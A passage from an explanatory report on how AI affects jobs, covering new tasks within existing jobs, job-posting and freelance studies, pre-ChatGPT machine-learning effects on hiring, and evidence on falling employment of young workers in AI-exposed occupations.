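The job counts in the previous section leave out new tasks in existing jobs, such as a teacher working out whether a chatbot wrote a pupil's homework or a lawyer drafting a company's rules for using AI.

Most new work probably starts under old titles like these. Suppose AI creates one hour of checking a week for each of a law firm's 20 paralegals. That is 20 hours a week, or half a full-time job. The firm would be unlikely to hire a part-time "AI output reviewer", because its paralegals already know the documents. A separate title makes sense only once the task fills somebody's week. Freund and Mann (2025) call this process "job transformation" and argue from history that automation changes the tasks within jobs long before it eliminates the jobs.

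Surveys that ask about jobs also miss these changes. A YouGov poll described in Fortune (2026) asked American workers whether they had landed a job since 2023 that did not exist before AI, such as data labeler or compliance specialist. The teacher and the lawyer would both have answered no. Few workers reported any AI-related job change.

### How employers rewrite jobs

Employers list tasks in their job advertisements, so a change in those lists may show a change in the jobs. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) studied more than 188 million American postings from Lightcast, dated January 2021 to June 2025. They sorted the postings into 25,349 groups by occupation, industry and seniority, then drew 5% of each group in every half-year, for a sample of 9.4 million.

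One language model extracted three to ten tasks from each posting. A second model judged whether generative AI could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task counted fully if an ordinary chatbot could do this, half if this would require extra software built around the AI model, and zero otherwise. Wang and colleagues averaged the results into an exposure score between 0 and 1, giving double weight to tasks that need specialized skills. A posting for a technical consultant who builds web applications scored 0.87, and one for a retail sales associate scored less than 0.1.

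Most exposure scores give every job in an occupation the same fixed number, but this one changes when employers change what they ask for. The average rose to 0.415 in early 2022, declined through 2023 to a low of 0.378, and then partly recovered. The average for the period after ChatGPT was 0.389, just under 4% lower than the 0.404 average for the period before it.

The average can fall because employers advertise fewer of the exposed jobs, or because they rewrite the jobs they still advertise. To see how to separate the two, suppose employers advertise only for copywriters and nurses.

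| | 2021 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Copywriters' share of postings | 50% | 40% |
| Nurses' share of postings | 50% | 60% |
| Copywriters' exposure | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Nurses' exposure | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average exposure | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The average falls by 0.10. The change in the mix of postings alone would have lowered it by 0.06, to 0.44, and the change in copywriters' tasks alone would have lowered it by 0.05, to 0.45. These add up to 0.11, which is 0.01 too much because the change in tasks now affects fewer copywriters than there were in 2021. The joint effect of the two changes corrects for this.

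Wang and colleagues made the same calculation for all their groups, comparing each quarter since the third quarter of 2023 with 2021. They added up the sizes of the three effects, regardless of whether each raised or lowered exposure. Hiring for different jobs made up 52% of that total, rewriting the same jobs 39.5%, and the joint effect 8.5%. In the example, the shares would be 50%, 42% and 8%, with the joint effect counted as 8% even though it made the fall smaller.

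Rewriting accounted for 45% of the change in the middle group, compared with 24% in senior jobs and 18% in junior ones. The middle group makes up 87% of the sample because it includes every posting without clear wording about seniority.

AI may not have caused all of these changes. Average exposure peaked months before ChatGPT appeared, and employers had begun shifting senior hiring away from exposed jobs by the second quarter of 2022, when interest rates were rising. Many exposed jobs are in finance, information and professional services, where hiring is sensitive to interest rates. When Wang and colleagues compared jobs within each industry, the hiring effect shrank but did not disappear.

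The rewriting is harder to explain by interest rates, because it was close to zero until the third quarter of 2023, about when companies could first buy business versions of chatbots, and it stayed much the same when measured within industries. But employers may also have changed how they word advertisements, and a reworded advertisement may list different tasks for the same job. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, found that American job advertisements became much easier to read after November 2022, and suggest that recruiters had begun writing them with language models.

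Even if AI caused all the rewriting, lower exposure would not mean that jobs had gained new tasks. An employer who deletes "draft press releases" from a posting lowers its score without adding anything. Replacing that line with "meet clients" also lowers the score, but people met clients long before AI. A new task can even raise the score. The model rated one of the technical consultant's duties, developing AI agents that search company documents, as half exposed, so adding that duty to a job with a low score would make the job look more exposed.

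### Old tasks in new places

A more direct approach is to look for particular tasks, as Meisenbacher and colleagues did in more than 155 million job advertisements from 2015 to 2025. The advertisements came from the National Labor Exchange (NLx), a nonprofit partnership between an employers' association and state workforce agencies. Their program compares the sentences in each advertisement with the more than 20,000 task statements in O\*NET and keeps only close matches. They estimate that about 85% of these matches are correct and that the program finds a little over half of the tasks it should.

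In advertisements for computer and information research scientists, tasks involving machine learning and data mining grew considerably over the decade. This existing occupation was taking on more AI work, but the growth was gradual, began years before ChatGPT, and involved tasks already on the O\*NET list.

The results for software developers are more striking but less reliable. "Assign duties or responsibilities to project personnel" was not among their ten most common tasks in 2015, and by 2025 it made up 43.8% of the top ten. Developers might be turning into managers, but some of the growth may come from stock phrases that the program misreads. It found this task in a sample barista advertisement that doesn't mention any projects, and the task's share also rose from 0.6% to 6.0% across all occupations.

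The program can find only tasks that O\*NET already lists. If an employer advertises for someone to test whether a language model's answers are reliable, the program either matches this to an older task that sounds similar or discards it. For some occupations, the latest O\*NET data date from 2006. The NLx data can therefore show a known task spreading to new jobs, but not a task that nobody did before.

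### New combinations

Jobs can also change when employers ask one person to do tasks that used to be separate. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) looks for this on Upwork, a marketplace where clients around the world post projects for freelancers. Three of the six authors work for OpenAI and three for Upwork, which supplied the postings. Both companies benefit when people believe that AI creates demand for human work.

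The study sorts the work in each posting into more than 400 standard tasks and lists every pair of tasks that the client wants together. A project that needs AI-generated video, editing and motion graphics contains three pairs. A pair counts as uncommon if it appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI. Postings count as AI-related if they ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. On average, 8.4% of the pairs in these postings were uncommon, compared with 2.4% in other postings.

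The new combinations mostly consist of existing tasks. In 98.6% of the uncommon pairs, each of the two tasks had appeared in at least 200 earlier postings. Most often, the client had added an AI task to a traditional one, such as connecting a chatbot to an existing application. Among pairs of two traditional tasks, 2.2% or 3.4% were uncommon, depending on how Chin and colleagues defined an AI task. The share is about the same in postings that have nothing to do with AI, so there is little sign that AI has led clients to combine traditional tasks with one another in new ways.

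A new combination of tasks can grow into an occupation, as happened when companies began hiring data scientists to do both statistics and programming. But a rare pair of tasks in a freelance project may equally be a client's one-off request.

AI-related projects also involve more work. Compared with other projects in the same category and month, their fixed budgets were about 52% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, while the advertised hourly rate was only 1.5% higher. The study doesn't show that AI was the reason, since clients who want AI work may have bigger projects.

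### What workers say

In March 2026, the research organization Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,021 American adults. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that among employed people who use AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes, 21% had started new tasks because of AI and 27% had existing tasks replaced by it. Nearly half of those with new tasks had not lost any old ones, so roughly one in ten of the whole group had only gained tasks.

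The same survey has also produced lower figures. Allwork.Space's *Half of U.S. Adults Used AI Last Week* (2026) reports that AI had enabled 15% of full-time workers to take on new types of work and had taken over parts of the job for 20%. Epoch AI asked only employed people who used AI, so the 15% is probably a share of full-time workers who use AI. If half of all full-time workers use it in a given week, as adults in general do, the share of all full-time workers would be nearer 8%.

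A task can also be new to the worker. Epoch AI gives the example of a data analysis that would ordinarily require knowing how to code. An office manager who does one with AI has gained a task, but the company's data analyst may have lost it. Using AI for another occupation's tasks seems to be common. Chin and colleagues cite OpenAI research on work-related ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks, which found that 43.5% involved an occupation other than the user's own. In July 2026, a second survey, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), found that 20% of employed adults use AI for at least one task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

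Unlike Epoch AI, a Danish survey collected examples of new tasks. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports the answers of 25,000 workers surveyed in late 2024 in 11 occupations that chatbots are especially likely to affect, including teachers, lawyers, software developers and office clerks. Among chatbot users whose employers had done nothing to promote the tools, 8% had taken on entirely new tasks. Where employers encouraged chatbots or provided tools or training, the share was about 17%.

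These are percentages of chatbot users. In workplaces that did nothing, only 41% of workers had ever used a chatbot at work, so about 3% of all workers there had new tasks from using one. Chatbots also created extra work for 4% of people who had never used one, and for 10% of the teachers among them, mostly because their students used AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard sorted the workers' descriptions of their new AI-related tasks into types:

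| Type of task | Share of new AI-related tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content and ideas | 42% | Prompting AI for marketing copy |
| Reviewing output, ethics and compliance | 35% | Detecting AI-generated homework |
| Fitting AI into the workplace | 26% | Writing rules on the use of AI |

The first type is the least convincing as new work, because marketing staff already wrote copy and now produce it differently. The third is more clearly new, but much of it may be temporary. Humlum and Vestergaard think this type is so common because companies are still at an early stage of adopting the technology. They also found no effect of chatbot use on pay or hours, even among workers with new tasks.

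*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) points out that workers who adopt chatbots may be people whose jobs were changing anyway. It cites an experiment by Dillon and colleagues that gave some workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. Those workers spent less time on email, but neither the number nor the mix of their tasks changed. This is a serious objection to taking the survey answers at face value. But it doesn't rule out new tasks that arise when an employer reorganizes work around AI, because the experiment gave individuals a tool without changing how their organizations worked.

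### Is checking AI's work a new task?

Over a third of the new tasks in the Danish survey consisted of reviewing AI output or making sure that people used AI properly. This could be considered real new work, because it takes skill and employers pay for it. It could also be considered overhead from using the tool, like clearing a printer's paper jams, because a customer who wants a contract has no separate use for the checking.

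Whether checking AI output counts as a new task affects how much work AI is said to create, but not how much labor employers need. Suppose a paralegal used to spend ten hours drafting a document and now spends three hours checking an AI draft. If checking counts as a new task, AI displaced ten hours of work and reinstated three. If it counts as part of using the tool, AI displaced seven hours and reinstated none. Either way, the document takes seven fewer hours of human work than before.

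Checking AI output adds to total work only if AI makes something that nobody would otherwise have paid for. A manufacturer that never translated its manuals into Finnish might now do so with AI and pay a translator to spend two hours correcting each one. Those two hours are extra work by either definition.

Most checking seems to be light. In the July survey, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%. But they used only 6% with no changes, so they nearly always gave the output some attention. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Epoch AI found no consistent link between the time saved and the amount of editing, so corrections may not have caused the delays.

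Some of this work is also less new than it seems. Senior lawyers have always reviewed their juniors' drafts, and a junior who reviews an AI draft is doing a familiar task earlier in their career. Detecting AI-generated homework is newer, but it adds little to what pupils learn. It mostly helps teachers check that pupils did the work themselves, which teachers could once take for granted.

How long people keep checking AI's work depends partly on how reliable AI becomes and whether AI can do the checking too. Outside requirements may also matter. Companies pay auditors partly because laws and investors require an independent opinion, however good the company's own accountants are. If courts or insurers insist on a human signature on AI-drafted contracts, people could keep checking them long after they stop finding many mistakes.

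## What did AI do to hiring and employment before ChatGPT?

Before ChatGPT, AI changed whom individual companies hired, but economists could not detect an effect on employment in whole occupations or industries. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI cut back on hiring for non-AI jobs, while companies that invested heavily in AI grew faster than their peers.

Before ChatGPT, AI was mostly predictive machine learning, which companies used to forecast sales, spot fraud or recommend products. Economists have been able to follow its effects for five to eight years, longer than generative AI has been in wide use.

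### The rise in AI vacancies

In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) studied nearly all the vacancies that American employers posted online between 2010 and October 2018, using data from Burning Glass Technologies (now Lightcast). They counted a vacancy as an AI vacancy if it listed a skill such as machine learning, image recognition or machine translation. The number of AI vacancies grew throughout the period, and much faster from about 2015. It rose in every industry, but most in information, professional and business services, finance, and manufacturing.

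In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) studied résumés and vacancies and found that the share of AI jobs grew more than sevenfold between 2010 and 2018. But the share started near zero, and AI jobs were still a tiny fraction of all vacancies in 2018.

The companies that hired AI specialists were unusual. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Liudmila Alekseeva and coauthors, which used the same vacancy data, as evidence that firms with more cash, higher markups and more research spending invested more in AI. These firms might well have grown faster than others even without AI, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

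### Less hiring at exposed workplaces

To get around this problem, Acemoglu and colleagues scored each establishment by how well AI suited the work it was hiring for in 2010–2012, before most companies had adopted the technology, rather than by whether it used AI. They defined an establishment as all of a company's vacancies in one local area. They left out the information and professional services industries, where many firms sell AI to others.

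The scores came from three existing indices of occupations' exposure to AI. Felten and coauthors asked online workers how closely areas of recent AI progress, such as image recognition, relate to the abilities each occupation needs. Webb compared the wording of AI patents with job descriptions. Brynjolfsson and coauthors rated how suitable tasks are for machine learning, including some tasks it could not yet do.

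The researchers compared establishments that differed by one standard deviation in exposure, roughly the gap between finance and mining. By the Felten index, AI vacancies grew about 16% more at the more exposed establishments between 2010 and 2018, while other vacancies there grew about 14% less. There were too few AI jobs to make up the difference, so total hiring fell too.

The timing is consistent with an effect of AI. Exposure had no clear relationship with other hiring between 2010 and 2014, but the gap was about 12% between 2014 and 2018, when AI vacancies took off. Exposure to ordinary software didn't explain the gap. Among branches of the same company, the gap for the whole period was smaller, at about 5%, but still statistically significant. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because a company's overall performance can't explain a difference between its own branches.

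However, this finding depends largely on one way of measuring exposure. Webb's index gave similar but less stable results, and the index by Brynjolfsson and coauthors showed no consistent fall in hiring. Acemoglu and colleagues reasonably expected this, because that index measures what machine learning might do in the future and also poorly predicted which establishments would hire AI specialists.

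When the researchers converted vacancies into employment, they estimated that non-AI employment was about 7% lower by 2018 at the more exposed establishment, but the margin of error included zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a version of the task model to explain why hiring could go either way. If AI fully replaces people in some of a workplace's tasks, then for small changes,

change in other jobs = exposure × [(sales response − 1) × saving − 1]

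Exposure is the share of the work that AI can now do, and the saving is how much cheaper AI makes that work. The sales response is the percentage by which sales volume rises when costs fall by 1%. The final −1 is the displacement effect, and the rest is the productivity effect.

Suppose AI takes over 10% of an office's work and does it for 30% less, and each 1% cut in costs raises sales by 2%. Other jobs then fall by 7%. To keep all its staff, the office would need sales to rise by more than 4.3% for each 1% cut in costs, and few businesses see sales respond that strongly. Hiring can also fall because a company keeps the savings as profit instead of cutting its prices.

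The skills requested in vacancies changed too. Between 2010 and 2018, the average establishment dropped 4.7 mentions of old skills per vacancy and added 6.3 mentions of skills it had previously requested less often or not at all. Establishments with one standard deviation more exposure to AI dropped about 0.8 more mentions per vacancy and added about 0.95 more. Both changes were concentrated in the same few fields, including engineering, marketing, finance and information technology.

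Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that AI replaced some tasks and created others that required new skills. The evidence for replacement is stronger. When they compared branches of the same company, the branches more exposed to AI still dropped more old skills but no longer added more new ones. The researchers suggest that companies added the new skills at all their branches or at headquarters. A newly requested skill is also only an indirect sign of a new task.

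### When AI takes over one task, and when it takes over the whole job

Two jobs with the same exposure score may fare quite differently. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast automatic telephone switching, which took over operators' work and eliminated their jobs, with a tool that fills in expense reports for academic economists, leaving them more time for research.

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measure this difference with two numbers. The first is the average exposure of a job's tasks, weighted by their importance. The second is concentration, the weighted average of the squared gaps between each task's exposure and that average. The table shows two imaginary jobs, each with four equally important tasks.

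| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average exposure | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Economist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

AI does the same amount of work in both jobs. The economist can stop doing one task and spend the time on the other three. The operator has no unaffected task to move to, so the employer gets the same work from fewer operators. In Hampole and colleagues' model, demand for an occupation falls as the average exposure of its tasks to AI rises, but increases as that exposure becomes concentrated in fewer tasks. If AI improves a few tasks enough and doesn't affect the rest, employers may want more people in the job.

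This depends on whether the remaining tasks are worth doing more of. An economist can always do more research, but a clerk who no longer files documents may have no other work that the employer needs. The model builds in this assumption by treating a job's tasks as complements, meaning progress on one makes the others more valuable.

### What companies used AI for

To test the model, Hampole and colleagues needed to know which tasks each company used AI for. They searched the online profiles of employees at publicly traded American companies from 2014 to 2023 for people who described building AI systems, and had a language model extract what the systems were for. For example, it extracted "forecast risk and fraud" in car, card and home lending from one JPMorgan Chase employee's profile. They found more than a million uses in about 500,000 job descriptions.

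A program then compared each use with about 20,000 tasks listed in O\*NET. It treated a task as exposed to a use if the pair was among the 5% most similar in meaning. A company's exposure for a task depended on how many AI uses the company had and what share of them matched the task.

People in the same occupation can have different exposure to AI at different companies. At JPMorgan, AI for fraud detection and financial forecasting overlapped most with the tasks of accountants and other financial specialists. At Walmart, AI for pricing and supply chains overlapped with the tasks of buyers and purchasing managers.

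The method misses companies that buy all their AI from outside. But its estimates of AI use by industry and firm size have a correlation of 0.9 with those from the Census Bureau's business survey.

Employers did ask less often for the skills used in exposed tasks. If one task was a standard deviation more exposed than another in the same occupation at the same company, mentions of the skills it required fell by about 2% more over five years. The change is small, but it supports the idea that the AI was replacing people in those tasks.

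### How much of the loss did growth make up?

Companies that choose to adopt AI may already differ from those that don't. Hampole and colleagues therefore looked for a reason to adopt AI that was unrelated to a company's prospects, and used the universities where each company recruited in 2005–2009. State Street, a Boston bank, recruited heavily from New England universities, while BNY Mellon, a similar bank, recruited mostly in Pennsylvania, New York and New Jersey. If one bank's usual universities later trained more AI specialists, that bank could adopt AI more easily. The main results were only slightly weaker when the researchers left out the 50 universities and 50 companies with the most AI workers, along with all high-tech industries.

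Using this method, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure reduced an occupation's employment at a company by 14.5% over five years, relative to other occupations there. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration raised it by 7.5%. For example, customer service AI gave sales managers and telemarketers similar average exposure, but sales managers' exposure was concentrated in fewer tasks, so the model predicts smaller losses for them.

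One standard deviation more AI use also raised a company's total employment growth by 6.8 percentage points over five years. Some of the new jobs were even in occupations exposed to AI, though they did not necessarily go to the people who had lost theirs.

Once all three effects are combined, little change remains at most pay levels. Within companies, employment in jobs near the 90th percentile of pay fell by about 3% relative to the lowest-paid jobs. But well-paid jobs were more common at the companies that adopted AI and grew, so their share of all jobs in the sample rose slightly. The results for groups of occupations vary more:

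| Occupation group | Effect of AI on employment over five years, relative to the average |
|---|---|
| Legal | +7.6% |
| Architecture and engineering | −1.3% |
| Business and financial | −2.2% |
| Food preparation and serving | −4.6% |

AI did not replace cooks and waiters, but their employers rarely used it and grew more slowly than companies that did. Legal workers gained because machine learning could do little of their work and many of their employers were growing.

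The estimates are differences from the average, so they cannot show whether AI raised or lowered total employment. They also leave out all companies that are not publicly traded and computer occupations, which include about half of the people who build AI systems.

### Why companies that invested in AI grew

Babina and colleagues also found that public companies that invested more in AI grew more. They measured investment by the change in the share of a company's workers who had AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, one standard deviation more investment was associated with about 20% more growth in sales and 18% more in employment. The companies that invested more had not been growing faster beforehand, and the gains appeared two to three years after they invested. Babina and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a test based on university recruiting, similar to the one that Hampole and colleagues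 later built on.

They attribute the growth to new products. Companies that invested in AI registered more trademarks and product patents. AI can make it cheaper to work out which products will succeed, and it can be a product itself, as with an AI trading platform. These companies did not increase their sales per worker, which suggests that they hired people to produce the additional products and had not found ways to do the same work with fewer people.

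Hampole and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI use raised productivity by 7.5 percentage points over five years. The two teams used different data and periods, and nobody has established why their results differ. The difference matters because new products create a need for more workers, while productivity may also rise because companies need fewer. Morse and Nain (2026) found that companies whose inventions drew on AI increased employment through both new products and better processes, and that automation was not the main reason.

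These findings are consistent with the fall in hiring at exposed workplaces. In Acemoglu and colleagues' data, too, establishments that hired more AI specialists hired more of everyone else. Their negative result applies only to AI adoption driven by the kind of tasks a workplace does, which is a small part of all adoption. A company may build AI to launch a new service or to process its claims with fewer clerks, and a count of AI specialists doesn't show which.

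### Why national figures showed nothing

Acemoglu and colleagues repeated their test on whole industries and occupations and found no clear relationship between AI exposure and employment. One reason is that the effect was small relative to the economy. AI vacancies in finance rose about ninefold between 2010 and 2018. But by the researchers' rough estimate, the part of this increase that came from replacing tasks reduced other hiring in finance by only about 1%. Ordinary ups and downs in the industry would hide a change of that size over eight years.

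Suppose an industry has 100 companies with 1,000 workers each, and ten of them adopt AI and cut 5% of their staff. Comparing those ten with the rest would show a clear difference, but the industry would have lost only 500 of its 100,000 jobs, or 0.5%. If the other companies hired half of those workers, the loss would be 0.25%.

If companies that adopt AI grow by taking customers from rivals, their growth may not raise national sales or employment. Babina and colleagues found that industries that invested more in AI grew in both sales and employment, which is evidence that the gains did not come entirely from rivals. But the gains went mainly to companies that were already large, and the data covered only publicly traded companies, so they would not show whether small private competitors lost work.

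In *AI, Productivity, Innovation*, Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026) estimate that AI raised productivity by 8.87% at the companies that adopted it and that productivity fell by 0.7% at the others. Together, these changes raise economy-wide productivity by 0.61%.

The national test's industry data stop in 2016, just as AI hiring was taking off. The best estimate was that one standard deviation more exposure to AI reduced an industry's employment by 0.05% a year. The margin of error ran from a loss of about 0.2% to a gain of about 0.1%, which rules out heavy job losses but not modest ones.

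### What carries over to generative AI

Hampole and colleagues expect the same three forces to apply to generative AI: less demand for exposed tasks, a shift of effort to other tasks, and growth at the companies that adopt it. Their estimates probably don't apply to it, because generative AI does different tasks. Earlier machine learning affected little legal work, while language models draft contracts and summarize cases. Legal occupations, which gained the most from the earlier technology, are therefore among the more exposed to generative AI.

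Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, found that Webb's older exposure index also did not predict which companies would slow their recruiting after a major release of an AI programming agent in September 2025, once they accounted for industry and company characteristics. An exposure measure based on companies' share prices did predict this.

Companies can adopt generative AI without hiring specialists, so researchers can also no longer use those hires to identify which companies use AI. Not needing specialists may speed up adoption, and it probably means that adoption creates fewer specialist jobs per company.

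The time lags seen with earlier AI probably apply to generative AI too. AI investment took two to three years to show up in company growth, and Brookings points out that earlier technologies took years or decades to affect economic data because businesses first had to reorganize around them. The lack of a national effect by 2018 is therefore weak evidence about what machine learning did later, and a weak effect in the first years of generative AI would be equally weak evidence about its eventual size.

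Perhaps the most important question is whether AI will take over a few of a worker's tasks or most of them. Workers kept their jobs in the machine-learning period partly because AI took over only some of what they did. A chatbot that drafts emails also leaves an office worker with other tasks. But an AI agent that reads a request, looks up the records, writes the reply and files the result does most of a clerk's job. That clerk is more like a telephone operator, whose job was automated, than an economist, who still has other work to do.

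## Has employment fallen in the occupations most exposed to generative AI?

Total employment in these occupations has kept growing, a little more slowly than elsewhere, but employment among people in their early twenties has fallen. In payroll records from ADP, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was about 11% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, while the number in less exposed occupations was about 10% higher. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused, because higher interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom affected many of the same occupations around the same time.

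### How researchers make the comparison

Most researchers score occupations by AI exposure and compare employment in high- and low-scoring occupations before and after November 2022. They use the low-scoring occupations to estimate what would have happened to the others without generative AI. This works only if nothing else affected the two groups differently, which is a strong assumption for occupations as different as programming and construction work.

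The most common exposure scores come from a 2024 article by Tyna Eloundou and coauthors. Each task scores 1, 0.5 or 0 based on whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, a test that Wang and colleagues later applied to job postings. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) calculate averages of 0.74 for computer and mathematical occupations and 0.07 for construction.

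These ratings describe what AI could do, while the Anthropic Economic Index describes what people use it for. Anthropic matches conversations with its Claude models to O\*NET tasks and classifies them as automation use, complementary use or neither.

Exposure ratings can differ widely from actual use. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, a report from Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) find that language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude's actual use covered only 33%. Authorizing drug refills is rated 1, yet they saw no one using Claude for it. The ratings seldom err in the other direction, since only 3% of Claude use was for tasks rated 0. The usage data are also limited because they cover only one company's models, which programmers use especially heavily.

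### Young workers in the payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in the sample each month. About 30% of the records lacked a job title, and where possible they filled in the missing titles from the same worker's other records. They then divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou and coauthors' exposure ratings.

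| Employees | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. Employment fell among 22- to 25-year-olds, but they make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses hardly affect the total.

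The much-quoted gap of 19% comes from the last two rows of the table. For every 100 young people who worked in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their number had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations, there would have been 110. Since 89 ÷ 110 = 0.81, employment was 19% lower than that. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

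Some of that growth may result from the losses. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes an electrician lowers employment in the exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones. If AI only redirected young people in this way, without changing how many of them had jobs, the right benchmark would be employment among all 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample, which fell by 2%. The shortfall in exposed occupations would then be about 9% instead of 19%.

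Earlier versions of the study reported gaps of 13% and then 16%. Those figures came from a regression that adjusted for changes affecting each firm as a whole, so they aren't comparable with the 19%. By the new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened by four percentage points in 11 months.

The gap in young people's employment between the most and least exposed occupations comes from hiring. Employers hired fewer young people than before, and hiring fell further in the most exposed occupations. Young people also left their jobs less often, and this drop in departures was no smaller in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones. Base pay shows no comparable gap.

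Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic index to separate automation from complementary use. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, but not consistently in those where they mostly used it to help with the work. Employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with automation use one standard deviation higher. The difference was smaller for each older age group up to 40, and for people over 40 it was too small to distinguish from zero.

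This is the study's best evidence that AI played a part, because it is hard to see why interest rates would reduce hiring mainly where people use AI for automation. The decline was also steepest in the states where people used Claude most. But both findings are correlations. Work that is easy to hand to a chatbot may also be easy to standardize or send abroad, and the states that use AI most may differ from the rest in other ways.

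### How much education and the pandemic explain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI, and they list several reasons for caution. They tested some rival explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows the gap in employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds, in percentage points.

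| Adjusting for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates or remote work barely changes the gap, but adjusting for education cuts it by half or more. After that adjustment, the −9.1 figure is only weakly significant, and the three smaller ones can't be distinguished from zero.

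This may be because something unrelated to AI hurt young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, or because AI is especially good at what colleges teach, which is largely written knowledge. In the second case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They treat the figures with and without the adjustment as the two ends of a range. Education can't be the whole explanation, since young people also lost ground in exposed occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

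The exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Office work suffered less than most in 2020, so by the middle of that year, employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations had gained about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since lost about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 took the exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position. A return to normal would explain the first part of the fall, but not why it continued for more than three years afterwards.

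### Do other data show the same thing?

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey than in ADP's records. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged the least exposed fifth by 2.2 percentage points in the survey, which was within the margin of error, and by 13.2 points in the ADP sample.

The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a lag of 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the ADP data. They differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where the exposed occupations lagged by 7.4 points in the ADP data but gained 24.5 points on the others in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of this difference. Young people may also have found exposed jobs with employers outside the ADP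 sample, which has few firms with fewer than ten workers.

Government administrative records support the ADP finding more clearly. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) used the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which link employers to their workers, and ranked industries within each state by exposure. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries and stayed stable in less exposed ones. Most of the decline came from a drop in hiring right after the release. This makes it less likely that the ADP result only reflects which companies use ADP. But every industry employs people in both exposed and unexposed occupations, so Tucker's data can't show which kinds of job disappeared.

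Researchers who looked at unemployment found little or no effect. Massenkoff and McCrory combined the ratings with Claude usage to measure workers' "observed exposure". The gap in unemployment rates between the most exposed quarter of workers and the 30% with no exposure has hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a difference of roughly one percentage point, so the result rules out a white-collar recession but not a smaller effect.

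Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer of 2026, by which time they thought enough workplaces were using AI for an effect to appear. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers or rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees.

The unemployment rate isn't a good measure of this problem, however, because it counts only people who are looking for work, as Ozimek and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, point out. It therefore leaves out a student who stays at university because nobody is hiring. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving directly into jobs from outside the workforce, and little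 of it to layoffs.

Fairlie and Wu partly dealt with this by also counting people who say they want a job. This added almost two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. Massenkoff and McCrory found a sign of weaker hiring. Since ChatGPT appeared, the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds start jobs in the exposed occupations has averaged 14% below its 2022 level, though the result is barely significant. They found no such fall for workers over 25.

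A decline in young people's hiring appears in several sources, but its size is uncertain. The national surveys are too small to settle the question because they include few workers in their early twenties in any one occupation.

### Interest rates and the hiring slowdown of 2022

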